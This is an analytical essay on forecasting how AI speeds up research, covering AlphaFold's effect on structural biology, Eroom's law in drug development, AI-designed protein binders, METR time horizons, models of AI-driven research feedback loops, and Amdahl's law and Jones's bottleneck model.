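Laboratories that used AlphaFold deposited more structures and moved towards less familiar proteins. This shift was smaller than the odds suggest. Most structures from every group still resembled earlier ones, and the average similarity to the closest earlier structure was only 1.7% lower for laboratories that used AlphaFold. Their structures also tended to be less sharp, possibly because unusual proteins are harder to study.

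The main doubt is whether AlphaFold caused the increase, since ambitious researchers might both adopt new tools and deposit more structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson ran the same comparison for people who cited other prominent new methods in structural biology and found weak or no increases in deposits, which makes general ambition a less likely explanation. But a biologist who is about to solve several structures has a particular reason to cite AlphaFold, so deposits could rise after the citation even if AlphaFold didn't cause the rise. The laboratories were also less closely matched than the individuals, with AlphaFold laboratories depositing more structures on average from the start.

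The 45% increase for individuals and Hill and Stein's flat total could both be right, though they seem to conflict. After AlphaFold's release, about 9% of the crystal structures with a reported starting model used one of its predictions. If AlphaFold let the researchers who produced those structures produce 45% more of them, and nobody else gained, the total would rise by only about 3%, which is too little to see in yearly counts. Alternatively, much of the 45% may reflect which researchers chose to use AlphaFold rather than its effect on their output.

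The patent result is weaker evidence of an effect specific to AlphaFold, because individual researchers who used it saw an increase in patent citations similar to that of researchers who used other new prediction methods. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2, directly or through a chain of other papers, were about twice as likely as other papers to receive a clinical citation, but this effect came entirely from papers further down the chain. Researchers and laboratories that took up AlphaFold saw no clear increase in clinical citations.

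Hill and Stein compared proteins instead of people, which avoided the problem of who chooses to use AlphaFold. Only about 8% of well-studied proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added much more information about the other 92%. Excluding papers on structure itself, research on that 92% rose 16 to 25% relative to research on proteins with known structures, and the relative increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024. This is better evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study. It does not show that they discovered more in total, because some of the increase could come from biologists switching from one set of proteins to the other.

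### Eroom's law

The long-run trend in drug approvals, at the other end of the process, is very bad. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over 60 years, that is a fall by a factor of 2^(60/9), or about 100. Scannell's team named the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it was the reverse of Moore's law. Research productivity fell faster in drugs than in the US economy as a whole, where it halved every 13 years.

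By 2010, the average new drug cost $2.17 billion in research spending, including failures. A Soft Machines blog post, *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, extended the trend of rising costs to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's entire economic output. The post called the extrapolation ludicrous, but the trend had fit the industry well for sixty years.

Meanwhile, drug research tools became much better and cheaper. Chemists could make and test far more molecules, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing. In *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell gives two main explanations for why these gains did not produce more drugs per dollar.

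The first is that old drugs are hard to beat. When a drug's patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper and works as well as before. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies have little reason to look for another drug for a disease that a cheap one already treats well, so research moves to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where decades of work have produced little.

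The second is that researchers gave up, or ran out of uses for, their most productive methods. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tried drugs on patients in ways that would now be unacceptable. Researchers also had animal and laboratory tests that were good at predicting which drugs would work in people, for example against bacterial infections or high blood pressure. They used those tests to find effective drugs, which became cheap generics, and companies then had little use for the tests. The diseases that still lack effective drugs are largely those with poor tests. Scannell argues that how well a test's ranking of drugs matches their ranking in patients matters more than how many drugs researchers can test, which explains how productivity could fall even as testing became much faster.

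The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. If it had continued, the figure would have halved again by 2019, but it rose modestly instead. Annual approvals, long between 20 and 30, roughly doubled, though spending also grew. Scannell credits genetics with much of the change. Researchers could now identify patients whose illness, often a rare one, had a simple genetic cause, and build good laboratory tests for that cause.

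Some of this was a growth break, because genetics made it easier to find drugs that work for certain patients. Some was closer to a measurement break, because the average new drug now had fewer eligible patients, so approvals were not quite comparable with earlier ones. AlphaFold 2 played no part in either, because drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to develop, and one approved in 2015 typically began development between 2000 and 2005. Forecasters measuring AI's effect should compare future approvals with the record since 2010, because comparing them with Eroom's law would credit AI with a change that came before it.

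### AI's effect at each stage so far

After choosing a protein to target, researchers look for molecules that attach to it, improve the best ones, test them in animals, and then run trials in people. AI has made the most visible progress in designing the molecules. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models designed small proteins, called binders, to attach to 15 target proteins. The models ran existing protein design software and received no scientific guidance after they started. Two outside companies made the designed proteins and tested them in the laboratory.

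The models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, and 354 of their 1,320 designs attached. The success rate for individual designs ranged from 23% to 35% depending on the model and setup, compared with a usual 10 to 15%. Adaptyv Bio had held a public design competition for one of the targets. On that target, 40% of the designs from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model worked, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' entries. Each run took one or two days, while specialists have historically needed weeks or months per target.

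Most of the targets were common benchmarks with plenty of published research, so a less familiar target could be harder. Anthropic left out one of the original 16 targets because its laboratory results were inconclusive. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth surface clearly attached to it. Claude Opus 4.8, the less capable of the two models overall, succeeded on a protein involved in inflammation where Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why. Even so, the speed and success rates are a clear improvement on ordinary practice. But small binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug, and Anthropic notes that even for standard types, strong binding is only the first step.

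Published experiments on whether molecules attach to proteins show no sign yet of the shift that AlphaFold caused in basic research. Hill and Stein found no significant increase through 2024 in tests on proteins whose structures had been unknown, though their estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of their results private. Biologists may first need to find out what these proteins do in a disease. A chemist can use a structure to see where a molecule could attach, but there is little reason to spend money on the protein if nobody knows whether blocking it would help a patient.

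Some drugs found with AI had reached human trials before the latest models were released. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90% of them succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's historical average. About 40% succeeded in Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, similar to the historical average. Few of the drugs had reached Phase II, so that figure is very uncertain. We would expect this pattern if AI helped chemists make safer, more drug-like molecules but did little to help them choose what to target.

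Approvals will take longest to show the effects of AI. A drug project that began with AlphaFold's first predictions in July 2021 would normally reach the market between 2031 and 2036. In April 2026 Hill and Stein thought it was too early to expect such drugs even in trials. Projects that used older AI methods could finish sooner, but any approvals among them would be weak evidence about the models of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that, across the field, AI can propose large numbers of new molecules, but trials remain costly and take years.

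### If discovery took no time

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four for discovery and then eight for animal studies, human trials and regulatory review. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years, or two thirds as long. Any further speedup would have to come from the remaining steps. A later section gives the general formula.

Developing drugs faster also does not by itself produce a lasting increase in the number of new drugs each year. If companies start 50 projects a year and five of them succeed, they will produce five drugs a year whether each takes 12 years or eight. Shortening development from 12 years to eight would get each drug to patients four years earlier and cause a temporary surge as projects already under way finished sooner. The yearly number would then return to five unless companies started more projects or more of them succeeded,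 so a forecast that extended the surge would be much too high.

Eroom's law is about the number of new drugs per dollar, so the time saved matters only if it also cuts costs. If discovery also took a third of the money, making it free would give 1.5 times as many drugs per dollar. That gain is substantial, but it would offset only about five years of the decline the industry used to see under Eroom's law.

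Changes outside the laboratory can shorten drug development more than instant discovery would. During the AIDS epidemic, regulators sped up their reviews, and the HIV drug saquinavir reached approval in about six years. Anthropic says many of the obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science. Whether regulators would accept similar speed for less urgent diseases is a political question that we can't answer from past approval times.

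### Could better candidates fail less often?

The example assumes that the share of drugs that fail in trials stays the same. If AI lowered that share, it could raise productivity much more than faster discovery would. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. Raising this to one in five would halve the number of drugs a company has to test for each approval. If trials were the main cost, drugs per dollar would nearly double, reversing about nine years of Eroom's law. Even if every drug were approved, drugs per dollar would rise only tenfold, far short of reversing the hundredfold decline.

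Designing drug candidates faster does not by itself raise their success rate in clinical trials. Suppose chemists have 1,000 candidates, of which 10 would work in patients. A laboratory test passes 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, so 8 good drugs and 198 bad ones go into trials, and about one in 26 succeeds. If AI supplies 10,000 candidates of the same quality, 80 good drugs and 1,980 bad ones pass the test. Companies could find ten times as many drugs, but they would need to run ten times as many trials, and about one in 26 would still succeed.

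Suppose they keep the same 1,000 candidates but improve the test so that it passes only 5% of the drugs that don't work. About 50 bad drugs then go into trials with the 8 good ones, and one in seven succeeds. This example illustrates Scannell's argument about the quality of tests. Better candidates would help too. If 20 of the 1,000 worked instead of 10, the original test would give a success rate of about one in 13.

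For this purpose, though, a candidate is better only if it is more likely to help patients. A molecule can attach tightly to its target and still fail because the target has little to do with the disease. Anthropic's tests measured attachment, so we can't infer from them whether drugs designed this way would fail less often in Phase II. Some other kinds of failure might become less common. For example, stronger binding can allow lower doses, so fewer drugs might fail because the dose they need causes side effects.

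Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, mainly because the data on poorly understood diseases are too unreliable to train it well. He was writing before general-purpose models could run a whole design project, and he now seems to have underestimated what AI can do in chemistry. But his point about data still holds, because a model can't learn which laboratory results predict patients' responses if the results are wrong and few patients have received similar drugs.

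AI might help produce the missing knowledge. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on the role of proteins in disease had shifted strongly towards the previously unsolved proteins by 2024. Drugs could plausibly act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of these. Stanford HAI describes new "virtual cell" models, which are meant to predict how cells respond to drugs. If such models predicted patients' responses well, they would be the better tests that Scannell thinks the industry needs. Researchers still have to check the models' predictions by experiment.

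Companies have weak incentives to pay for better tests. If a company develops a better disease model and uses it to show that a treatment mechanism works in patients, rivals can pursue the same mechanism without having paid for the model. New molecules are a safer investment because patents protect them. Scannell notes that around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, chosen with laboratory and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. If AI makes molecules cheaper, companies could send even more weak candidates into trials, which would lower the success rate.

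The recovery after 2010 is the best reason to think that fewer drugs could fail. Genetics helped researchers choose the right target for the right patients, and productivity stopped declining after sixty years. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, where single genes matter less. If AI can help researchers make those choices for common diseases, forecasters should see the improvement in Phase II results several years before they see it in approvals.

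## AI progress when AI does the research

AI researchers can test most of their ideas on computers, without the years of trials that a new drug needs. A better model can also do more of the next round of research, so AI progress can change its own pace. AI development is therefore one of the first places to look for signs that AI is breaking a research trend.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues for extrapolating from past trends. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run a model, and the compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI found no compelling reason for this growth to stop before 2030, after considering limits such as shortages of money, data, chips and electricity. On that trend, the largest models of 2030 would use about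 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. The hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which investors might accept if AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year.

One objection is that AI also improves through better algorithms. Epoch AI answered that the most important algorithms are those that let developers use more compute, and that finding them, according to some evidence, takes compute too. It conceded that AI could improve faster than forecast if compute is not the bottleneck.

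Epoch AI predicted what AI will be able to do by extrapolating its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Once AI starts to make progress on a benchmark, its scores tend to keep rising predictably with more compute. If these trends continue, by 2030 AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures in biology. Epoch AI expected desk-based research to advance more than research that requires physical work, and thought AI was unlikely to have contributed to an approved drug by 2030.

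This method cannot forecast abilities on which AI has made no progress, because there is no trend to extend. One of Epoch AI's examples was proving a substantial new theorem without human help. Epoch AI therefore presented its forecasts as a minimum.

### The forecast after fifteen months

Progress in mathematics has far exceeded that minimum. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The more modest forecast about formal proofs also came true early. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 lines. These results don't contradict a minimum, but a mathematics department that had planned for only that much progress would have been badly unprepared.

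Better data on the models would have given little warning of these results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the groundbreaking mathematical results began after OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Even a forecaster who had predicted the loss exactly would not have known that 0.76 would be enough to produce them.

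The emphasis on compute has held up less well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

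Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
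| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The main difference is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other three models but scored below o1 and o3. The table shows that a forecaster who followed only pretraining would have missed a large part of the progress. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

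Benchmarks can also make AI look more useful than it is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses benchmark results as time horizons, which people can compare with their own work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated each model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

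chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore still fails at many much shorter tasks.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In January, METR (2026) used a revised set of tasks to estimate that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. The previous tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so the change of tasks alone shortened that estimate by a fifth.

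Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the slower trend gives about 20 hours for the end of 2026, and the faster one gives about 40. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

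That may have been right, but Opus 4.6 was weak evidence for it. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The old trends would have raised the horizon to about 6.5 or 7.5 hours in the two and a half months between the two models, and both figures lie inside that interval. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D) are also getting harder to measure.

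### Is the curve about to flatten?

Growth that looks exponential can be the early part of an S-curve. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is the original rate multiplied by (1 − h/ceiling), where h is the current horizon. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, a 12-hour horizon would still be growing at about 99% of the original rate, and the rate would fall to half only when the horizon reached 500 hours. The record so far therefore cannot rule out a distant ceiling.

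Benchmark scores level off simply because models run out of questions to get right. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Time horizons have no such maximum in principle, but METR needs longer and longer tasks to measure them.

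Reinforcement learning gives a better reason to expect a slowdown. Companies initially used very little of it, so for a while they could multiply the compute they spent on it at modest cost. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, that compute can grow only as fast as the budget does, and progress should slow somewhat. Anthropic considered an S-curve in its June 2026 report on AI-driven research and thought it unlikely, according to The Decoder.

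Later models have not shown a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster that October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores for Anthropic's models then sped up again, rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

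AI is improving at ordinary work, but from a much lower starting level. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update reported that agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, were completing more of the company's research tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

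Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each range represented by its middle, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This is a doubling every five months, in line with METR's trend. Extending the same curves to 80% success gives a horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The 80% estimate is very rough because it lies well outside the data, but it fits the technology writer Ramez Naam's claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. So extrapolating the 50% horizon may give about the right date for when AI can sometimes do a task, but much too early a date for when researchers can leave it to do the task unsupervised.

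### When a better model speeds up the next

None of these extrapolations accounts for AI doing a growing share of the research. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work of a given quality the same chips can do, and let C be all the research done so far. Suppose that each doubling of C produces r doublings of A:

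A = C^r

To double A, researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. After each doubling of A, the chips do twice as much research per month. The time each doubling takes is therefore

time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, so each doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes more. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

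| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| r = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| r = 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings would occur within 41 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the process. If r is 0.5, progress would slow even with AI doing all the research. Both values are plausible judging by other fields, since the figures given earlier for declining research productivity imply an r of about 0.3 for the US economy and 5 for chips.

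Companies also keep buying chips, which makes a weak feedback loop more useful. Suppose that r is 0.5 and the chips used for research double every year. If research grows only with the chips, efficiency doubles every two years. If AI does the research, efficiency can settle into doubling every year. Research then doubles twice a year, once from new chips and once from better software, and with r at 0.5, two doublings of research produce one doubling of efficiency. Progress stays twice as fast as before but doesn't keep accelerating. An observed doubling of the pace, like the one METR found at Anthropic, therefore doesn't show that r is above 1.

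Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, r is above 1 only if research input grew less than sixfold a year. If research input grew as fast as the compute in the largest training runs, r would be between 1.1 and 1.3. But some algorithms only help in very large models, so part of the sixfold gain may come from scale, which would lower r.

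Naam puts r much lower. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, he estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the model above, an r of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the long-run pace by only 11 to 25%. METR measured a much larger recent speed-up, but that could be mostly a temporary burst from people handing work over to AI, which would happen whatever r is.

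### Experiments still take compute

The simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they share a limited number of chips for experiments. Suppose that doubling the AI researchers without adding chips speeds up research by only 41%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r)/1.41 times as long as the last, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. With r at 1.5, each doubling would take 12% more time than the last, whereas the simple model predicts 21% less.

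OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), identifies compute as a limit that may matter more as others ease. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but the company had also bought much more compute, so agents can't explain all of the increase. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep coding agents for three months. These researchers clearly valued agents highly, but not as much as most of their compute.

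Better software relaxes the limit somewhat, because it also reduces the computing power experiments need. A researcher who chooses experiments well also needs fewer of them. Neither helps much if an idea has to be tested on a full-sized model before anyone can trust it, since a company can run only a few such tests.

AI agents have also been better at small improvements than large ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. Six AI models got up to $10,000 per run for experiments and their own running costs. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. No model was cost-effective compared with people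 on budgets above $3,300, and some were not on any budget. Stronger models have come out since, so these amounts are probably out of date, but a feedback loop would fade if agents stopped finding improvements as budgets grew.

### How much of the research AI does

AI's share of research at Anthropic has risen very quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on the company's internal work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area.

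Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extended this kind of data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The series covers six months, so the extrapolation is bold. The index also measures work rather than results. Agents are cheap, so staff can give them tasks that would never have been worth a person's time, which raises AI's share of the work without replacing anyone.

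The same problem affects counts of code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, but a minimal share of their output went into high-level planning. As AI takes over the easier tasks, people spend more of their time on the tasks it can't do, and these become the bottleneck.

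METR's assessment is more useful because it starts from results. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Quotations in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* give the 1.9-fold speed-up a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, but was not confident about this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

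Lorica also gives reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

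Even so, a substantial speed-up at Anthropic is likely, and AI probably caused much of it. Many forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and the METR team had not expected much acceleration.

### Choosing which experiments to run

If compute for experiments is scarce, AI can help most by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. A run could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each problem became the baseline.

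The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) for about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then.

This looks like a clear growth break, but the quality of the final solutions has doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two results are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows towards the end. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that ends at 95% has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a gain of about 5% in quality doubles the multiplier. Steady improvement can therefore look like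 a sudden acceleration as models approach the experts' level.

For the feedback loop, the multiplier is still the more relevant measure, because it shows how much more a company can get from its compute. But the problems were easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance. Of the models' 540 final solutions, most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained an invented component. The experts' solutions contained none either, so the lack of invention reflects the problems as much as the models.

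Jaffe and Sherburn also put the three-month doubling time into a model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The model's probability that better choice of experiments alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it rests on less than a year of data from problems that each fit on a single chip.

### Does the old trend already include AI?

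A forecaster who extends the trend in AI progress and then adds extra progress for AI's help may be counting that help twice, as can happen with DNA sequencing machines in biology. Programmers at AI companies have used coding assistants for years, so the trend already includes whatever the assistants contributed.

Past trends in AI progress mostly don't reflect research led by AI. Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were on the rise and AI could do very little research. As late as February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D. Trends fitted to data up to 2025 therefore can't include much of the effect of AI-led research. Trends fitted to data that includes 2026 contain some of that effect, so a forecaster who uses them should add less for it.

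A smooth trend could also hide AI's growing contribution. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress by people alone would slow, and AI may supply just enough extra effort to keep the trend steady. Progress would then slow if companies stopped using AI for research. Moore's law similarly held steady for decades while the number of researchers working on it multiplied.

The evidence for acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz says that, from public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the internal models that METR saw. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's later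 evidence makes that conclusion look too cautious, at least for Anthropic.

A forecaster in late 2026 therefore has good reason to use a faster rate than the pre-October 2025 one, but much less reason to assume that the rate will keep rising. If r is well below 1, Anthropic's pace should settle at some multiple of the old one once AI has taken over most of the work it can do. If r is high enough to overcome the limits on experiments, the time between doublings should keep shrinking through 2027, even if Anthropic's chip supply grows no faster than before.

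## Estimating the speed-up from the tasks AI cannot yet do

Forecasters of AI research can use data from the months since AI began doing much of the work. For chemistry or history, they have hardly any such data, and older data may mislead them. Another method, which does not use past growth rates, is to list the tasks that make up research in a field, estimate how many of them AI can do, and work out how much the remaining tasks limit the overall speed-up.

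### Why infinite speed gives a finite gain

Suppose a biologist spends ten hours on each result, four on analysis and writing and six at the bench. If AI does the analysis and writing instantly and for free, each result takes six hours, so the biologist produces 10/6, or 1.67, times as many. In general, if AI frees a share s of the time each result takes, a share of 1 − s remains, and output rises by a factor of

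1 / (1 − s)

This assumes the biologist spends all the freed time on further results, and that each still takes as much bench work as before. The earlier drug example, in which free discovery gave 1.5 times as many drugs per dollar, uses the same formula, with s equal to one third.

If AI is k times as fast as a person instead of instantaneous, the factor is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when part of it speeds up. With s at one half, AI ten times as fast as a person raises output 1.82-fold, and AI a hundred times as fast raises it 1.98-fold. Output can't more than double, however fast the AI is, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

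The gain from taking over more tasks has no such limit. Output doubles when AI frees 50% of the time, rises tenfold at 90%, and rises twentyfold at 95%. A rough estimate of s is therefore enough for forecasters when s is low, but when it is high, an error of a few percentage points can change the predicted output greatly.

### Jones's model

The formula treats every task as an absolute bottleneck. Benjamin Jones, the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge, relaxes this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025). A laboratory in his model has a fixed budget and gives each task to people or machines, whichever do it more cheaply. Its rate of progress is

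ζ × Z^φ × D / [s(μ/M)^b + (1 − s)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival from a cancer, and D is the budget. Machines do a share s of the tasks. M is their average productivity at those tasks and μ is their price, so μ/M is the cost of a unit of work from a machine. H and w are the productivity and wage of researchers, so w/H is the cost of a unit of work from a researcher. Progress gets harder as Z rises if φ is negative and easier if φ is positive. ζ is a constant that sets the scale.

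The exponent b equals θ/(θ − 1), where θ measures the strength of bottlenecks and is always negative in this model. If θ is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on the scarcest task, but if it is close to zero, doing a lot of one task can largely make up for a shortage of another. For example, a chemist with unlimited simulations might need fewer experiments because the simulations help them choose better ones.

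Dividing by the progress of a laboratory where people do everything cancels the budget and the constants, and gives

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s × C^(−b)]^(1/b)

where C is how many times cheaper machines are than people at the tasks they do. When θ is extremely negative, b is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with C in place of k. Free AI then gives 1/(1 − s) again. When θ is −1, b is one half, and free AI gives the square of that.

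The square comes from two separate gains. If free AI does half the tasks, the laboratory can move its whole budget to the other half, which then gets twice the effort. If bottlenecks were absolute, progress would only double. When θ is −1, the unlimited supply of AI's work doubles the speed again, so progress becomes four times as fast.

Estimates for very cheap AI depend heavily on θ. If free AI does 60% of the tasks, the speed-up is 2.5 with absolute bottlenecks, 6.25 with θ at −1, and 15.6 with θ at −1/2. Jones favours a value near −1, the median in a study of hundreds of fields that he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated θ from how teams' output varied with their members, so the estimate may not apply to people working with machines. But θ was below zero in every field, and history also suggests strong bottlenecks. Jones points out that the calculation for one large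 statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has sped up far less.

Jones also calculates what it would take to make progress ten times as fast, starting from a laboratory where machines do half the tasks and account for a third of spending. With θ at −1, this is possible only if AI takes over at least about half of the tasks that people still do, however good it is. Machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of those tasks, but only 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%. AI that does most tasks fairly well would therefore speed up research more than AI that does a few extremely well.

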